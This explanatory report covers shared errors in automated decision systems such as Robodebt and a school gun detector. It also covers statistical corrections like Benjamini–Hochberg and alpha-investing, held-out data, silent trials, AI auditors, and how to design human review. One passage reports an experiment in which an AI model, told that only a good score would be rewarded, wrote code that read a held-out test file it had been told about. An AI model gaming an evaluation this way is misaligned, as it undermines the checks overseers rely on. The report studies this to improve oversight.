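Suppose 40 clinics use automated recommendations, and each clinic has a 5 per cent chance of receiving a wrong one this week. On average two clinics go wrong, whether their errors are separate or shared. The difference is in how far a given week can depart from that average. If n is the number of clinics, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between any two clinics, then:

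variance of the number of errors = n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation between clinics | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 1 (one shared error) | 2 | 8.7 |

If 40 clinics each went wrong in one week in 20 and their errors were independent, ten or more would go wrong together in about one week in 50,000. If they all shared the same error, all 40 would go wrong in one week in 20, and none in the other 19. Even a correlation of 0.1 between clinics' errors would more than double the standard deviation of the number that go wrong each week, compared with independent errors.

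Errors that affect every site in the same week are not always worse than errors spread over time. If each wrong recommendation wastes £1,000 on a shuttle, the average cost is £2,000 a week in every row of the table. Shared errors do more damage when sites depend on one another for help. If two clinics cancel the wrong appointments, their patients can go to the other 38, but if all 40 clinics make the mistake, patients have nowhere else to go.

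A shared error is also harder to find by comparing sites. The clinic manager could test the parking explanation by checking whether clinics with no construction saw the same rise in cancellations. But if the software miscounts cancellations everywhere, every clinic shows the rise, and she may conclude that patients across the region have become less reliable. Comparing welfare offices would not have exposed the error in Robodebt, because they all used the same method, so somebody had to compare the debts with payslips.

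### The argument for large-scale harm

Some researchers worry that automated advice could cause harm on a much larger scale than a single worker's mistake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that when several organisations buy the same AI system, the weaknesses they share can amplify a failure and cause widespread disruption. In full, the argument has four premises:

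1. Many sites use the same system, so they can make the same mistake at the same time.
2. Staff act on its recommendations quickly, before anyone has checked them.
3. Nobody compares the recommendations with what turns out to be true.
4. Some of the resulting actions cannot be undone.

If all four premises are true, one error could do lasting harm to many people before anyone stops it. The three cases support some of these premises better than others.

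**Many sites share one system.** Robodebt and the child benefit suspensions are clear examples, since in each case one department applied one rule nationwide. The gun detector is a less clear example. All schools in Baltimore County have used it since spring 2024, with more than 7,000 cameras by the district's count and 9,500 by the inspector general's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists a second false alert in the district, at Parkville High School, after which staff reportedly moved students.

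But the same product made the opposite mistake in Nashville, Tennessee, in January 2025, when it missed the gun a student used to kill another student and himself. Officials blamed the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. The same software can therefore make different errors at different schools, because their cameras, lighting and buildings differ. In Baltimore County, the alert procedure may have been a more widespread weakness than the software's error, if principals at other schools also received alerts and cancellations as separate texts.

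**Staff act quickly.** This describes the police response in Baltimore County, where the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert, but it fits the other two cases poorly. Robodebt ran for years, and its harm did not depend on a frontline worker hurrying to follow a recommendation. A person who did not reply to a letter could end up with a debt. HMRC likewise stopped the payments first and asked for proof afterwards.

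Workers do not always follow automated advice either. In the Colorado meetings that Eiermann and colleagues analysed, only two teams changed their decision after seeing a risk score. The second premise would be more accurate if it said that the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. That wording covers all three cases and applies to slow organisations as well as fast ones.

Robodebt shows that an error can reach many people even when outcomes are compared. Tribunal members checked debts against the law and people's evidence, and repeatedly rejected the scheme's method. By the end of 2016, the scheme was already under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The people who found the error could not end the scheme, and it was not ended by those who had the power to do so.

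Fortune (2025) reports on Gaggle, software that warns schools about what students write and store online. Companies that sell such software keep their false-alert rates private, so schools learn them only by keeping their own count. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 caused by homework. These figures became public because the district had kept records, which the Associated Press requested and analysed.

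**Some actions cannot be undone.** A government can cancel a debt and restore a payment, but a family that missed its rent in the meantime may not get its home back. An inquiry cannot establish how far a Robodebt notice caused any of the deaths that followed as precisely as it can recalculate a debt, but that is no reason to leave those deaths out. In Baltimore County, nobody fired a gun. Allen's family says he is in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting. The lawyers argue that the students were lucky, because a frightened teenager might have run.

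The cases therefore support a somewhat different argument. A shared error can harm many people even if staff move slowly and outsiders discover it, as long as the system acts by default and no one able and willing to stop it learns of the error.

### Central correction and human mistakes

One change can correct a shared system everywhere, an advantage that the argument leaves out. In November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. If hundreds of officials had made separate mistakes, the government would have had to reopen each file. HMRC could likewise restore its payroll check for all future cases at once, and Baltimore County retrained all its administrators within weeks.

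The reply is correct about what a central authority can do, but Robodebt shows that doing it may take years. Nearly three years passed between the heavy criticism of late 2016 and the announcement in November 2019, and each new debt in that period repeated a mistake that outsiders had already described. The benefit of central correction depends on how quickly complaints reach the person who controls the system and whether that person has a reason to listen, and a government that expects savings from a scheme has a reason to ignore complaints about it.

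Central changes can also introduce errors. HMRC dropped the payroll check centrally, which affected the whole programme. A vendor that updates its model for every customer can also fix a fault or create one for all of them.

Human errors spread too. People decided to use averaging in Robodebt, and a manager could have told clerks with calculators to do the same. Reviewers trained on the same manual may also share its mistakes. At Kenwood, everything that went wrong after the reviewers cancelled the alert passed from person to person. The principal told the school's officer, who called the precinct, which sent police. Each may have assumed that the one before had checked.

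A clerk with a calculator would have needed far longer than the software to produce hundreds of thousands of debts. Some clerks might also have asked a claimant for payslips, or told a supervisor that the sums looked wrong. Their disagreements would have been a nuisance to the manager, but also a warning. When 29 research teams analysed the same football data, their conflicting answers showed readers that the choice of method mattered. Software that applies one method everywhere gives consistent answers, which people can easily mistake for correct ones.

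Consistency is still valuable if the method is good. A correct formula for the benefit would have treated every claimant alike, while clerks would have made scattered mistakes that few people noticed or appealed against. The case against Robodebt is that the formula was wrong and the department kept using it. This does not mean that welfare offices should calculate benefits by hand.

### From benefit payments to power and water

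The documented harms in these cases are false debts, lost income, distress, deaths that followed debt notices, and the detention of four students by armed police. None of the three cases involved a power grid or a water supply. Only the Baltimore County case involved an emergency service, and that was one police response at one school.

Claims about larger disasters are extrapolations. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that several systems in a financial market could misread the same news, react alike and cause a sudden crash. They also find that reported incidents involving over-reliance on AI increased from 2015 to 2025, as the use of AI grew. Three language models sorted the reports into categories, and one researcher spot-checked the results. The counts do not show that any given use of AI has become more dangerous.

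Suppose, to illustrate the revised premises, that 12 water companies use the same software to recommend how much chlorine to add. For one error to harm the customers of all 12, the software would have to misread conditions at every company in the same period, and each company would have to follow its advice without a separate check. An alarm that measures the chlorine in the finished water would prevent this harm, because it does not depend on the software. In Robodebt, the department did not measure anything that would have set off an alarm when it claimed money that nobody owed.

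Infrastructure could be more dangerous in other respects, because even a local error may spread through the network. A power line that fails can overload its neighbours, whereas a faulty debt notice does not make the next person's notice wrong. Governments have issued guidance for operators who want to use AI in such systems, which suggests that they take this possibility seriously but does not show how likely it is. The welfare cases are a reason to ask whether a utility has an independent alarm and someone with the authority to act on it, but they cannot be used to estimate how often both would fail together.

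### Why inquiries give no error rate

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, and reporters seldom investigate a system that works, so a reader who knew automated decisions only from inquiries would think they nearly always fail. The trials in Colorado and Nairobi, where tools seem to have helped or at least did no measurable harm, would never have led to a royal commission. Baltimore County officials say Omnilert has also captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement gives no examples that anyone could check.

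Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many decisions the system made and how many were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues worked from 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, but nobody knows how many uses of AI went unreported because they caused no trouble. Such a database is also more likely to include incidents that make a good news story than ones that go unnoticed, such as a stopped benefit payment.

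The Baltimore County figures come closest to an error rate but are easy to misread. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the inspector general found that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. That figure measures how often the alerts were wrong, not how often the district's procedure failed. Reviewers seem to have handled nearly all of several thousand alerts without sending armed police to an innocent student.

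A low failure rate can still be too high when there are many alerts. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is accurate and holds all year, reviewers cancel about 4,400 alerts annually. A procedure that stopped 99.98 per cent of them from going further would still send police to a school by mistake about once a year. The district could measure its failure rate by recording every cancelled alert that someone acted on anyway, including those that led only to a phone call.

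## Checks made before a recommendation is shown

The reviewers in Baltimore County had to cancel an alert that had already gone out. An organisation can also check an analysis before any worker sees it. These checks work even if workers notice nothing wrong, but each catches only some errors, and most also remove some true findings.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Suppose the clinic software makes ten comparisons, and five have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Statisticians lower the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by that number, which gives 0.005 here. This keeps the chance of reporting even one false pattern at or below 5 per cent.

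The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported patterns that are false, averaged over many searches. To hold that rate at 5 per cent, the software does the following:

1. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. It gives each p-value a limit, equal to 0.05 × its position ÷ the number of comparisons.
3. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and reports that pattern and every pattern above it.

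| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | No |

The software reports three patterns, whereas the Bonferroni correction would leave only one. A p-value can exceed its own limit and still count if a larger p-value is within its limit. For example, if the 0.008 had been 0.012, it would have exceeded its limit, but the software would still report the same three patterns because 0.014 is within its own limit.

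Correcting for multiple comparisons can exclude many real effects. The clinic software that made 2,000 comparisons without a correction reported 32 of the 40 real effects, along with 98 false patterns. If the real effects are equally strong and the comparisons are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction would leave about seven real effects and almost no false ones, and the Bonferroni correction would leave about three real effects. A manager who can check a finding with a phone call might prefer a false discovery rate of 20 per cent, which would leave about 15 real effects and four false ones.

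A correction deals only with chance and assumes that each p-value is valid. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) tested five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. A widely used test treated 30 overlapping samples of the same data as independent and gave three of the ideas p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass a strict correction. A valid test on separate data gave all five ideas p-values of 0.125 or more. According to Sargsyan, at least one of the ideas does help, so the valid test avoided false confidence but missed a real improvement.

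### Searches that never end

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can report anything, but dashboard software searches again every week. Suppose the software makes ten more comparisons next week, all with p-values above 0.05. With 20 comparisons the limits halve, and only the pattern with a p-value of 0.001 still passes. The software would have to withdraw two findings that the manager may already have acted on.

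Zhao and colleagues adapted a method called alpha-investing, which makes each decision final. The software starts with an error budget, W, of 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95). Before each comparison, it sets a threshold, α, of at most W/(1 + W) so that the budget never falls below zero. If the p-value is at or below α, the software reports the pattern and adds 0.05 to the budget. Otherwise, it deducts α/(1 − α).

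Zhao and colleagues propose five rules for setting the threshold. The table applies them to the same ten p-values, using settings from their experiments and assuming that every comparison uses all the data.

| Rule | Amount of budget risked on each comparison | Patterns reported, smallest p-value first | Patterns reported, largest p-value first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsighted | Three-quarters of the current budget, with the threshold capped at 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
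| Fixed | A tenth of the starting budget | 1 | 1 |
| Hopeful | A tenth of the budget held after the last discovery | 3 | 1 |
| Hybrid | As in the hopeful rule if over half of recent comparisons were discoveries, otherwise as in the fixed rule | 3 | 1 |
| Support | As in the fixed rule, but less for small subgroups | 1 | 1 |

The order of the tests matters most for the farsighted rule. Its threshold starts at 0.034 but drops to about 0.0006 after three misses in a row, so a p-value of 0.001 would then fail. An organisation using this rule should therefore test its most plausible ideas first. The fixed rule always uses a threshold of about 0.0047. Ten misses in a row would exhaust its budget, and each discovery adds enough to the budget for about ten more comparisons.

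In simulations with up to 64 comparisons, all five rules kept the average false discovery rate near or below 5 per cent. The fixed rule found more real effects when most comparisons had none, and the hopeful rule found more when real effects were common. The hybrid rule did reasonably well in both conditions.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the rules to 115 comparisons that people had made while exploring census data. The error rates of the fixed and support rules stayed well below 5 per cent, but those of the other rules rose as high as 9 per cent. Nobody knew which patterns were real, so the researchers counted a pattern as real only if it passed the Bonferroni test on the full dataset. This strict standard probably made the more generous rules look worse than they are.

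These tests do not show whether people make better decisions with such a system. The prototype, AWARE, counts every filtered chart as a comparison unless the user deletes it, so a manager who deleted the uninteresting charts would undo the correction. Users are supposed to stop exploring when the budget runs out, but Zhao and colleagues admit that this is hard to explain to them.

The guarantee is also limited. *SAFFRON* (2018), which presents a later method of the same name, notes that the original alpha-investing is proven to control only the marginal false discovery rate. This is roughly the average number of false patterns divided by the average number reported. Suppose the software reports one false pattern in half of all weeks and 19 real ones in the other half. The marginal rate is about 5 per cent, even though the only pattern the manager sees in half of the weeks is false.

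According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON controls the ordinary false discovery rate if the p-values with no real effect behind them are independent of one another and of the rest. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee to some related comparisons, which matters for a clinic where missed appointments and late arrivals tend to rise together.

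These later methods also miss many real effects. Sargsyan simulated 2,000 comparisons, 200 of which had a real effect, and averaged the results of 100 runs. With the usual threshold, the search found about 128 of the real effects, but 41 per cent of the effects it reported were false. With LORD, a method related to SAFFRON, 1.1 per cent of the reported effects were false, but the search found only about 58 of the real ones.

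### Confirming a pattern on new data

An organisation can also search one part of its data and test what it finds on a part it has held back. Zhao and colleagues show that this makes real differences harder to detect if the total amount of data stays the same. In their example, a test comparing two groups of 500 records has a 99 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Splitting the records in half reduces this to 87 per cent for each half, and the chance of detecting the difference in both halves is 76 per cent.

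A clinic gets new data all the time, so it can wait instead of splitting what it has. Suppose the 2,000 comparisons used one month's data and the next month provides the same amount. On the same assumptions as before, the approximate results are:

| Method | Real effects reported, of 40 | False patterns reported |
|---|---|---|
| First month, no correction | 32 | 98 |
| First month, Benjamini–Hochberg | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
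| Passes 0.05 in both months | 26 | 5 |
| Passes 0.05 in the first month, then Benjamini–Hochberg in the second | 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| Both months combined, Benjamini–Hochberg | 29 | 1 or 2 |

Combining the months and correcting for multiple comparisons finds the most real effects at a given error rate. But retesting on a later month can reveal that a pattern has ended, and it gives an estimate of the effect's size without the winner's curse, the overestimation that comes from selecting the strongest results.

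*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on AI agents. The agents looked for patterns in how other AI models behave, such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, at least 40 per cent of the patterns they reported were false. Retesting on fresh data with a statistical correction brought that rate close to the 10 per cent target, but the agents found 36 per cent fewer true patterns with the same number of queries.

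Madras and colleagues designed a method that adjusts to the number of patterns tested, and it recovered some of this loss. They had no list of correct answers, so they estimated the error rates by trying to replicate each pattern. Their agents could also get new data at any time by sending another query, whereas a clinic has to wait for patients.

Held-out data stop being a fair test once an analyst has used them to choose the next question, so Sargsyan gives each idea its own share of the held-out data. If a clinic holds back 2,000 appointments to test 20 ideas, each idea gets 100. A missed-appointment rate of 20 per cent then has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points if all 2,000 appointments were used.

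Held-out data also need to be stored where the analysis code can't read them. Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write analysis code and told it where the held-out file was. With ordinary instructions, its code never tried to open the file. When Sargsyan told the model that only a good score would be rewarded and that it should use any data it could find, the code read the file every time, unless the operating system had hidden it.

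Retesting will not remove an error that is present in both sets of data, such as a lasting change in how receptionists record cancellations.

### Trials in which nobody sees the alerts

Before buying a tool that flags patients, a hospital can test it on its own past records, which is called local validation. This can show that the tool performs worse there than in the vendor's tests. However, past records can also make a tool look better than it is. For example, a blood result may be recorded under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the result arrived hours later. The tool then appears to give a warning earlier than it could have in practice.

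In a silent trial, the software runs on live data and records each alert it would have sent, but staff do not see the alerts. If they acted on an alert and prevented the problem it predicted, a correct alert would look wrong. The hospital later counts how many alerts were correct, how early they came and how many each nurse would have received per shift.

Ordinary care still affects outcomes during a silent trial. The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are at low risk would pass, because doctors would keep sending those patients to intensive care. A silent trial also does not show how nurses would respond to an alert or whether patients would benefit, so it cannot replace a randomised trial.

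Both checks require enough cases. The tool described earlier detects 90 per cent of patients with a condition that affects 1 per cent of all patients. In a silent trial of 1,000 patients, it might detect nine of the ten who have the condition, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. A trial of 10,000 patients would narrow the range to about 82 to 95 per cent, but nobody would receive the 90 correct alerts during the trial, and some of those alerts might have helped.

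The hospital may also decide after the trial to raise the alert threshold. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 495 to 100 and correct alerts from 90 to 60. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 15 to 38 per cent, but the system misses another 30 patients.

### Withholding weak findings

Abstention means that the software withholds a recommendation because its evidence is too weak. Whether this helps depends on how well the software's confidence separates right findings from wrong ones. Take the 100 findings whose stated confidence was 95, 80 or 60 per cent, of which 70 were correct:

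| Findings shown | Number shown | Correct | Accuracy | Correct findings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 |
| 80% confidence or more | 80 | 58 | 72.5% | 12 |
| 95% confidence | 50 | 40 | 80% | 30 |

Even the strictest setting lets through ten wrong findings because the software assigned them high confidence. Abstention also fails when the software does not detect that a fact is missing, such as that the reminder calls had ended.

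A worker may also misinterpret the absence of an alert. If a tool gives no alert for a patient whose test results have not arrived, the nurse may assume the patient is safe. A message such as "not enough data to assess this patient" would prevent this mistake, though it would give the nurse one more thing to read.

Zhao and colleagues' prototype also estimates how much more data a pattern would need to become statistically significant, assuming that it continues. This could help a manager decide whether to wait. But if the pattern arose by chance, it will probably not continue in new data, so she should treat the estimate as a reason to test the pattern again, not as a sign that it is nearly proven.

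### Labels that separate a pattern from a cause

All the checks described so far could approve a real correlation that leads to the wrong action. A label can at least tell the worker what kind of evidence she has. The clinic software might use three:

- **Pattern only:** missed appointments rose in the weeks when construction closed the car park.
- **Compared:** they rose more than at similar clinics with no construction.
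- **Tested:** they fell more among patients randomly offered a shuttle than among the others.

These labels remove no findings, so a true finding is lost only when a worker ignores a useful pattern because it has a weak label. They prevent a manager from mistaking a coincidence in timing for the result of an experiment. But the labels can be wrong, because the comparison clinics may differ in some way that nobody recorded, and a trial at one clinic may not predict what would happen at another.

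Workers may not pay much attention to labels. In the nursing experiment, the software's notes on the patient data made little difference beside a prominent prediction. Letting the label determine which actions the software can suggest would probably be more effective. For a finding marked "pattern only", the software could suggest phoning some patients but not hiring a van.

Software might carry out some of the tests needed for a stronger label. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out what else should be true if a claim is correct, and tests those consequences one at a time. It converts the p-value from each test into a score, 0.5/√p in the paper's example, and multiplies the scores. A product of 20 is enough to accept the claim with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. For a claim about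 a gene's role in the immune system, the product was 0.5 after the first test, then rose to 2.67 and finally to 30.78.

Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists with PhD-level training did about as well as the system but took around ten times as long. The system's error guarantee holds only if a false claim would make every tested consequence false. Suppose the system tests whether parking causes missed appointments by checking whether patients who drive miss more of them than patients who take the bus. Drivers might miss more anyway because more of them have jobs, so the system could accept the parking explanation even if parking made no difference. Another language model checks whether each test is relevant, but it could also fail to detect this problem.

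### Having AI systems check each other

A reviewing model can catch many faults if it is given enough of the work. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the full record of each run. It rejected 53 to 57 per cent of analyses by agents told to look for support for the hypothesis, compared with 21 to 23 per cent of the other analyses. It could not settle the disagreements among the defensible analyses that remained.

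In fewer than 1 per cent of analyses, an agent misread which direction of effect would support the hypothesis, and the auditor missed it. A manager who received such a report might cancel a shuttle that was working. An auditor can also reject sound work, and Bertran and colleagues leave open how to evaluate an AI auditor.

Another option is to ask several systems the same question and trust the answer if they agree. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on about 52 per cent of questions, and the answer they agree on will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every question and still be right only 80 per cent of the time.

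| Cause of errors | Accuracy when all three agree |
|---|---|
| Each system errs independently | 98% |
| A shared fault misleads all three on 15% of questions, and other errors are independent | 83% |

When systems share a fault, their agreement is hardly more reliable than a single answer. Systems that read the same appointment records share any errors in them. Models from different companies may have learned from similar texts, and may all treat a clinic's cancellations as if they were recorded the same way all year. Disagreement is a more useful signal, but an organisation that withheld every disputed finding would lose some true ones, including those that only one system could detect.

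Organisations can also get the agreement they want by choosing which systems to ask. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a method in advance and running it on the next suitable model that any of several companies releases. When they tried this in March 2026, six of seven set-ups that had produced a false effect with the previous model did not do so with the new one. The method detected real effects about as often as a repeat with the same model, and the average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

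Part of that success comes from testing again, since even a model guessing at random would usually fail to repeat a false effect. A new model would also use the same food diaries, which omit any meals people forgot to write down. For the clinic, phoning 20 of the patients who missed appointments would be a better check on the parking explanation than using a fourth model, because the patients' answers would not come from the appointment records.

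## Review by frontline staff and specialists

Automated checks miss some wrong findings, and they cannot detect facts that nobody recorded, such as the reminder calls stopping in March. A person may know such a fact or know whom to ask, so organisations also have people review recommendations before acting on them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to appoint and train people. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter test than whether someone clicked "approve". It also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of doing so.

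### What a reviewer needs

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use a theory with four requirements for an effective reviewer. The reviewer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own attention and conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The theory treats all four as necessary. For someone who receives automated insights, they lead to five practical conditions:

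| Condition | What it means for the clinic manager | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the system | She can see booking numbers and other clinics' figures, and can phone patients | She can judge only whether the explanation sounds plausible |
| Competence | She knows what to ask about a rate that has risen | She has the figures but misreads them |
| Time | Her rota includes time for checking | She approves findings to clear the list |
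| Authority to refuse | She can reject or postpone the shuttle | Her objection changes nothing |
| No penalty for refusing | Her employer accepts reasonable refusals, even those that turn out badly | She follows advice that she doubts |

The last condition is easy to break by accident, for example if a hospital investigates every override that ends badly but never investigates a nurse who followed bad advice.

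Lack of time can make even a competent reviewer ineffective. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases. These findings are the experts' impressions rather than counts of the errors they found, but they suggest that reviewers need help choosing what to check.

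### Stating a view before seeing the evidence

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may find it hard to judge the case independently. One remedy is to have her write down her own view beforehand. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a similar approach that used charts instead of AI advice.

In an online study, 80 people answered questions about 16 relationships, such as whether families with more children have lower savings. Half the participants first drew the trend line they expected. Everyone then saw a scatterplot for each relationship and described what they thought the true relationship was. Six of the 16 scatterplots were deliberately misleading.

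| | Drew their expectation first | Saw the data straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 54% | 44.5% |
| Reported relationships that were false | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Average time for the whole experiment | 53.7 minutes | 53.1 minutes |

Drawing a line first took almost no extra time and improved people's conclusions, but nearly half of the relationships they reported were still false. Drawing the line helped about as much with reliable charts as with misleading ones.

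The design of the experiment probably favoured this remedy. Koonchanok and colleagues set the correct answers to match what 40 other people believed about each relationship, so participants' expectations tended to be right. Reminding people of a correct belief should help them, but a clinic manager who already suspects that parking is the problem may be writing down a wrong one.

A reviewer who records what she expects might then hold on to that belief more firmly. In one experiment, participants who had drawn their expectations were less willing to trust the larger samples, which were more reliable. One wrote that a large sample contradicting their belief was "wrong in some sense". Each person saw only two large samples, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

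It may be safer for a manager to write down several possible causes, and a fact that would count against each, before she opens the finding. That would at least give her a reason to think about the reminder calls.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Many designers hope that explanations will help people recognise bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI model. The researchers had altered some of the model's input data so that its advice was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the model's advice.

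The researchers compared people's initial judgements with their final decisions. On average, each person dropped 1.0 correct judgement to follow wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones, so the advice made them slightly less accurate even though they had formed their own judgement first.

Participants who found the AI more transparent followed more of its wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues' statistical model divides this relationship into three parts, where a positive number means following more wrong advice:

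| How perceived transparency is related to following wrong advice | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Directly | −0.26 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the outcome | +0.22 |
| Overall | +0.17 |

On this account, people who felt they understood the AI were better at resisting its mistakes in one way, but they also trusted it more and felt less responsible, and those effects outweighed the benefit.

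This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent, and people who tend to trust software may both find the AI clear and follow its advice. Across the two randomly assigned groups, the correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people (p is about 0.14). The study also used one kind of explanation in a low-stakes task, and people never learned how well they were doing.

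Organisations have a reason not to judge explanations by asking staff whether they are clear, because staff could find them very clear and still accept more wrong advice.

### Warnings, confidence displays and pauses

Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards that they did not test, such as reminding people that the final decision is theirs. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues had tested a similar reminder with people who used a dashboard to shortlist job applicants. People checked the recommendations more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision.

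People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this may be because careful people do both. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study still missed most flaws despite a warning on every task. A specific warning might work better than a general one. If the warning were "this software has no data on reminder calls", the clinic manager would know what to find out.

Koonchanok and colleagues found no clear benefit from displaying uncertainty. In a second experiment, 120 people first drew what they expected the data to show. One group then saw shading that showed how uncertain the pattern was, and another saw highlights on the points that contradicted their expectations. Neither group was reliably more accurate than people who saw a plain chart.

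That experiment tested uncertainty in data, not an AI system's stated confidence, which may itself be wrong. An organisation could replace the stated figure with one from its own records, such as "of the last 100 findings like this, 60 proved correct". The manager would then know how often to expect a mistake, but not whether this particular finding is wrong.

Software can also require a pause before anyone can accept a recommendation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that designs meant to make people think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance. But a pause gives people no new information. If the clinic manager looks at the parking explanation for another 30 seconds, she still has not seen the booking numbers. A 30-second pause on each of 585 alerts would also take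 nearly five hours, so it makes more sense to save pauses for the few decisions that could do serious harm.

### Three months of reviewing an AI assistant

These experiments were short, while real reviewers do the same job week after week. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five a week. The course's 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far more than the tutors could read.

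The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it achieved anything. After two months, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors particularly valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting cases. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, in response to the tutors' comments. Even so, the tutors were still unsure whether their reviews mattered.

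The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed having seen something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer. Reviewers at a clinic would similarly need someone in charge to decide, for example, how large a rise in missed appointments justifies spending money.

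The study is small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It describes how they experienced the work but doesn't report how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Still, it suggests that an organisation should tell its reviewers what it changed because of their reviews, since people who think nobody uses their comments have little reason to keep making careful ones.

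### The staffing problem

An organisation might have a specialist review every recommendation. The tool that checks 10,000 patients produces 585 alerts, of which 90 are correct. At six minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes 585 × 6 = 3,510 minutes, or 58.5 hours.

If the alerts arrive over a year, this is little more than an hour a week, and the hospital can review them all. If the same number arrive every week, it needs more than one and a half full-time specialists just to review them. That may still be worthwhile for a deadly but treatable condition, since each correct alert would take 39 minutes of specialist time to find. But few hospitals are likely to have that many specialists to spare.

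Suppose the hospital has 15 specialist hours a week, enough to review 150 alerts. If it tries to review all 585 weekly alerts, the backlog grows by 435 a week and reaches 1,740 after four weeks, which is more than 11 weeks' work. The specialist could keep up by spending about 90 seconds on each alert, but this would probably make the review a formality. Faas and colleagues argue that routinely approving every output is not oversight.

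The hospital therefore has to choose which cases the specialist sees. Three considerations matter most:

- Stakes: how much harm could a wrong decision do, including a decision to ignore a correct alert?
- Reversibility: could staff undo the action, and how soon?
- Uncertainty: are data missing, is the case unusual, or does the worker disagree with the software?

Software can report high confidence in a wrong result, so uncertainty should not be the only reason for specialist review. Specialists should also review decisions that could do serious or permanent harm, regardless of the reported confidence.

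### An escalation route

Escalation means passing a recommendation to a specialist before anyone acts on it. A written route tells staff in advance which recommendations to escalate, and what to do if nobody is available:

| Recommendation | Who decides | If no specialist is available |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to reverse, such as phoning patients or repeating a blood test | Frontline worker | Go ahead |
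| Costly but reversible, such as hiring a van for a month or referring a patient for a scan | Frontline worker, who escalates if data are missing or she disagrees with the software | Wait until an agreed deadline, or take a smaller step first |
| Serious or hard to reverse, such as stopping a benefit or starting a risky treatment | Always a specialist | Continue the current payment or treatment, and contact a named deputy |
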